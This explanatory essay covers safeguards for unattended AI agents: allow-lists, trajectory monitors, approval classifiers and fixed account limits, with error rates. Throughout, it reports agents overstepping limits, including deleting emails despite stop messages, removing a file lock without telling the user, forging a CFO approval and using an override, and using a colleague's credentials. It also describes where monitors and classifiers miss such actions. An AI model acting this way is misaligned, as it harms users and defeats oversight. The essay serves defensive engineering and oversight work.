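An allow-list solves much of this problem because the software blocks any action that isn't on the list. But the same action can have different effects in different places. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and compile a program again. The agent runs "make clean" and then "make", which are standard commands, but a file in the project determines what they delete. In one project they delete only files that the next build recreates, while in another they delete the source code and the project's whole history.

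The best response is to give the agent only narrow tools, as the maintainers did, because a tool that adds one label to one issue does roughly the same thing every time. But a coding agent usually needs a shell, so its operator has to limit what the machine can reach instead.

The effect of a narrow tool can also change. Suppose the project connects its tracker to its release system, so that adding the label "ready" publishes a new version. The agent's permission to add that label has not changed, but the agent can now release software at 03:00. A quarterly review might find this weeks too late, so whoever connects a new system to the tracker should check the agent's list the same day.

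### Permitted steps that add up to a bad outcome

Most controls check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. OpenAI argues that this isn't enough for models that work alone for hours, days or weeks, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. It wants safety systems to also assess the outcome a sequence of actions is leading to.

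This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to evade anything. Suppose somebody with a grudge against a contributor opens a few issues each week, politely suggesting that the contributor's bug reports repeat old ones. Each night the agent adds two or three "possible duplicate" labels, far below its cap of 48. After a month, most of that contributor's reports have the label and the maintainers have stopped reading them.

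A fixed rule can catch a sequence like this if someone thinks of it first. For example, the harness could count labels per contributor over 30 days. The secrecy tags in GitHub's design follow confidential data through any number of steps, so one rule covers a whole class of leaks. Neither rule would catch a different kind of sequence.

OpenAI addresses this with its monitor, which reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session. The company made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less, but it hasn't published how often either version interrupted harmless work or missed harmful work.

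Nobody sees the monitor's alert during an unattended run, so the operator has to make sure that a paused run stays paused until morning. The monitor also can't detect a pattern spread over thirty nights unless it reads the logs from earlier nights.

### Agents that keep trying

Weak limits used to work partly because agents gave up, as OpenAI's earlier models did. But the model that published its contest result on GitHub found a hole in its sandbox after looking for an hour.

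Suppose each attempt to get around a limit has a 1% chance of working, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is

1 − 0.99^*k*

which is 5% after 5 attempts, 18% after 20 and 63% after 100. Ending the run after 20 refusals therefore helps a good deal, but only if the harness counts the attempts. A model that searches for a hole from inside a shell may run hundreds of permitted commands before it tries a forbidden one. Attempts probably aren't independent either, since a capable model can learn from each failure.

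In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested how agents respond to a locked file. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had a second model simulate the user and the tools from there. The agent under test needed to edit a file but got an error that the file was read-only. Each of the three agents tried to get around the lock in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. In one session, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified a setting on the file as deliberate protection, removed the setting, and never told the user.

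A read-only error can also mean that somebody set the file up wrongly, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never broke the rule, but Kimi K3 still broke it in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of those sessions, it called the rule "a hard constraint from the project", then looked for a way around it. The same model played the user and judged the sessions, though a person who checked a small sample agreed with its judgments on all eight locked-file cases that the person could decide.

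The written rule clearly helped a lot. But a lock that the agent's own account can open doesn't enforce a limit, even if it shows an official-looking error message. The operator needs to control the lock from an account that the agent can't use.

### Instructions that get lost

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 emails from the main inbox of Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as a director of alignment and safety research at Meta. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox before she connected it to her main one. As it deleted the emails, it ignored the messages she sent from her phone telling it to stop, so she ran to the computer.

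According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, Yue believes the larger inbox triggered compaction. Compaction replaces earlier parts of a long session with a summary, which can leave out an instruction.

This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, and the coverage relies mainly on Yue's own posts. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports another possible explanation, which is that Yue deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files but, by her own account, may have missed something.

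OpenAI found that its models remember instructions less well over long runs, which gives some support to Yue's explanation. After further training, the new model kept to its instructions for longer, although OpenAI gives no figures. Training should make forgetting rarer, but an operator can't tell from the outside which night it will happen.

If compaction was the cause, weeks of good behaviour on a small inbox were no evidence that the agent would behave well on the large one. A rehearsal has to be at least as long as the real run, with as much text to read. The harness can also repeat the limits in every prompt, which adds little overhead. The most reliable fix would have been an email connection with no permission to delete. A way to revoke the agent's access from a phone would also have helped, because a message telling the agent to stop is another instruction it may not follow.

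### How often agents break rules they know

Agents also break rules they have just read, so forgetting can't explain every violation. Several benchmarks measure this by giving an agent a harmless job and a rule that makes the job harder. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives the agent a performance target that it can come closer to meeting by breaking the rule.

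*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an unattended run. It has seven fictional organisations with staff lists, documents, chat and work tools, and 97 scenarios in which the agent can finish the job only by breaking a rule. For example, a payment needs two signatures but has one. The user has left and everyone who could approve is away, so the agent should do what it can, stop and report.

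In one version the user states the rule in the task, and in another the rule is in an internal document that the task refers to. Lee and colleagues also ran each task with and without "persistence", in which the harness prompted the agent to finish the job and, if it stopped early, to continue, up to six times. The table gives the average share of runs in which 12 open models broke the rule.

| Where the rule was | Ordinary run | Run with persistence |
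|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Models differed widely in how often they broke the rule. With persistence and the rule in a document, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. Agents that broke the rule had rarely overlooked it. In 98.3% of violations under these conditions, the rule's text had appeared in the agent's context before it first used a work tool. A model examined 98 of these runs more closely and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down before acting.

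Every scenario behind these figures forces a choice between the rule and the job. Most of the issue-tracker agent's work involves no such choice, so the figures don't mean that it breaks a rule on one night in twelve. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models, and they prompted models to be persistent instead of testing models trained for long runs.

Half of the runs that broke the rule only with persistence did so before the harness first sent the agent back to work, so the opening instruction to finish was apparently enough. An operator should therefore leave "don't stop until everything is done" out of the saved prompt and say that unfinished work is acceptable. Limits should also go in the saved prompt, because agents followed the same rule much less often when it was in a document.

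The agents most often got around a block by using an emergency option in the work tools, meant for situations such as an open incident. An operator can remove that option from the agent's account. In one run, Muse Glimmer 30B wrote a note claiming that the chief financial officer had approved a regulatory return by email, then submitted the return using an override. The tool accepted both the note and the override. An approval step offers no protection if the agent can record the approval itself.

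Agents also exceed their authority when nothing blocks the task. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 scenarios that an agent could complete without exceeding its authority, and collected about 7,500 runs from four coding agents. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder containing some rubbish and the only backup of a set of passwords, and Claude Code deleted both.

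Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the paired scenarios when the prompt didn't state what the agent was allowed to touch, and in 0.0% when it did. Written limits worked better here than in *Unfinished-Bench*, probably because the agents could keep to these limits and still finish the task.

The rate of overstepping also depended on the harness. Agents running in OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues, overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs, depending on the model. In the other three harnesses, they overstepped in 5.4–27.7%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across the harnesses. At night nobody answers, so a harness that stops to ask gets less done, but leaving an issue unsorted does little harm.

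### Letting a model judge each action

An operator who can't foresee every action could have a second model judge each one as it comes up. Claude Code's auto mode, an unusually well-documented example, first allows actions that only read, actions that the user's own narrow rules permit, and edits to files inside the project. The second model, a classifier, judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

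The classifier, which sees the user's messages and the tool calls but not the agent's reasoning, works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reads the same text again, reasons about it and decides. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 tested) | Real overeager actions missed (52 tested) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000 tested) |
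|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is based on only 52 overeager actions, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because agents tried these dangerous actions in real sessions.

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. That suits a person who doesn't want interruptions. An overnight operator might prefer the more cautious setting. If a checker as strict as the first stage examined the issue-tracker agent's 40 nightly changes, it would wrongly hold three or four of them until morning. (The rates come from coding work at Anthropic, so they may not apply to issue trackers.)

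In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed. A user who says "clean up the PR", for instance, hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. In an unattended run, the saved prompt may be the only message from the user, so a vague phrase in it could seem to authorise a whole night of actions.

Independent tests have produced worse figures on harder cases. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests with a clear aim but an unclear target or scope. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked, partly because 36.8% of all the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier never examines. Among the actions it did examine, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the good ones. Ji and colleagues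 say these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose ambiguous requests on purpose. The results are still relevant to operators who write vague prompts.

Wu and colleagues tested commands whose effects depend on other files. Of 682 tasks with a hidden danger, 19.7% ended in harm with no approval step and 14.8% with auto mode. On a second set, in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroys a file, the share ending in harm fell from 71.6% to 62.7% with auto mode. They ran the classifier on an OpenAI model, so Anthropic's own version might do better, but it would also have to judge a command without seeing the hidden code run.

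Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and records which files it changes and which addresses it tries to contact. A model then compares those effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state. Harm fell to 6.7% and 7.8% on the two sets. On harmless versions of the second set's tasks, Caper wrongly blocked 1.0%. Wu and colleagues tested their own system, and they didn't test it against an attacker who knew how it worked. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the sealed copy, so it can't test an email or a public reply before it is sent.

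### What has changed since March

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 made it the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Many people now have a model approving their agent's actions, though they never chose this.

The classifier has also changed. It now blocks some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even if the user asks for them. If a command could discard unsaved work, the classifier first checks what would be lost. It also checks whether an upload would go somewhere public. Apollo Research's attacks got through less often after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

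Anthropic commissioned another test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with auto mode off, so the test is stronger evidence of the models' resistance than of the classifier's effectiveness.

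Anthropic hasn't published new values for the three error rates in the March table. The classifier may well be better now, but the only published figure for real overeager actions, 17%, is for an older version.

### Fixed rules or a model as judge

Willison objected to auto mode when it came out in March. He doesn't trust protections that rely on AI, because the same input can produce different decisions. He wants a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. He also pointed out that auto mode by default lets an agent install the software packages a project lists, so it wouldn't stop an attack hidden in one of them. The AWS and SANS specialists similarly say that a model must never be the control.

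The case for the classifier starts with how people behave. Evan Magnussen, the engineering manager at Garner Health, told Vorwerck that keeping lists of approved commands by hand was a tedious cycle. Many Claude Code users have given up on narrow rules and permit any Python script, so their lists protect them from very little. People who click through approval prompts also do badly. In Anthropic's tester study, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

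Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is only weak evidence for the classifier, because a model graded the harm, people may use the two modes for different work, and the figures don't show how often sessions in each mode get flagged.

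Willison compares the classifier with a well-built sandbox, while Anthropic compares it mostly with an inattentive person or no checks at all. In an unattended run nobody is there to approve prompts, so the operator's choice is between fixed limits alone and fixed limits with a classifier added.

If the classifier can only refuse actions that the fixed limits allow, it can't widen the agent's access. It costs some money and wrongly refuses some actions. Willison's objection is strongest when an operator uses the classifier as a reason to grant more access, because then a single wrong judgement can allow damage that was impossible before.

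The companies Vorwerck interviewed, which the vendor chose as success stories, use other safeguards alongside the classifier. Engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands outright. The software company Gusto sends its agents' requests to outside services through a proxy with narrow permissions. One Gusto engineer turns off auto mode and checks every call himself when he works on live systems.

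### Limits that survive both arguments

Two kinds of limit meet Willison's objection without the constant upkeep that people abandon. The operator can withhold access from the agent, or the receiving service can apply a cap to the agent's account. Both limits cover actions nobody foresaw, and neither depends on the model's memory.

Withholding access from an agent works only if the agent can't find that access elsewhere. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the agent's own login fails and a colleague's working credentials are in a nearby file. The three models used them in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. In some of the other sessions the agent never came across the credentials, so the rate among sessions where it did is higher. The operator has to keep other people's credentials off any machine the agent can read.

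A cap at the receiving service keeps counting when the harness restarts, and it covers every route that uses the same account. The service must also verify approvals itself and not give that account an emergency override, or the agent can do what Muse Glimmer did.

Judged this way, the issue-tracker agent's limits differ a good deal in strength:

| Limit (invented values) | What enforces it | What has to go wrong |
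|---|---|---|
| No confidential reports, no deletions | The tracker's permissions | The agent gets a maintainer's token, or the tracker has a fault |
| No direct public replies | The tracker's permissions and the harness | The same, and the harness fails too |
| No changes after 06:00 | The token's expiry and the harness | Someone issues a longer token, and the harness fails too |
| $20 a night for the model | The supplier's cap and the harness | Both counts fail |
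| 48 labels and 60 changes a night | The harness | A fault in the harness |
| No closing of issues | The harness | A fault in the harness |
| No promised dates in drafts | The prompt and a person | The model ignores the instruction and the reader misses it |

If the harness failed at 22:00, the agent could close every open issue on the tracker before its token expired. The maintainers could reopen them, but they couldn't recall the emails telling people that the project had closed their reports. They should ask the tracker's supplier whether it can cap changes per account. If it can, a cap of 60 a night would prevent most of the closures even if the harness failed.
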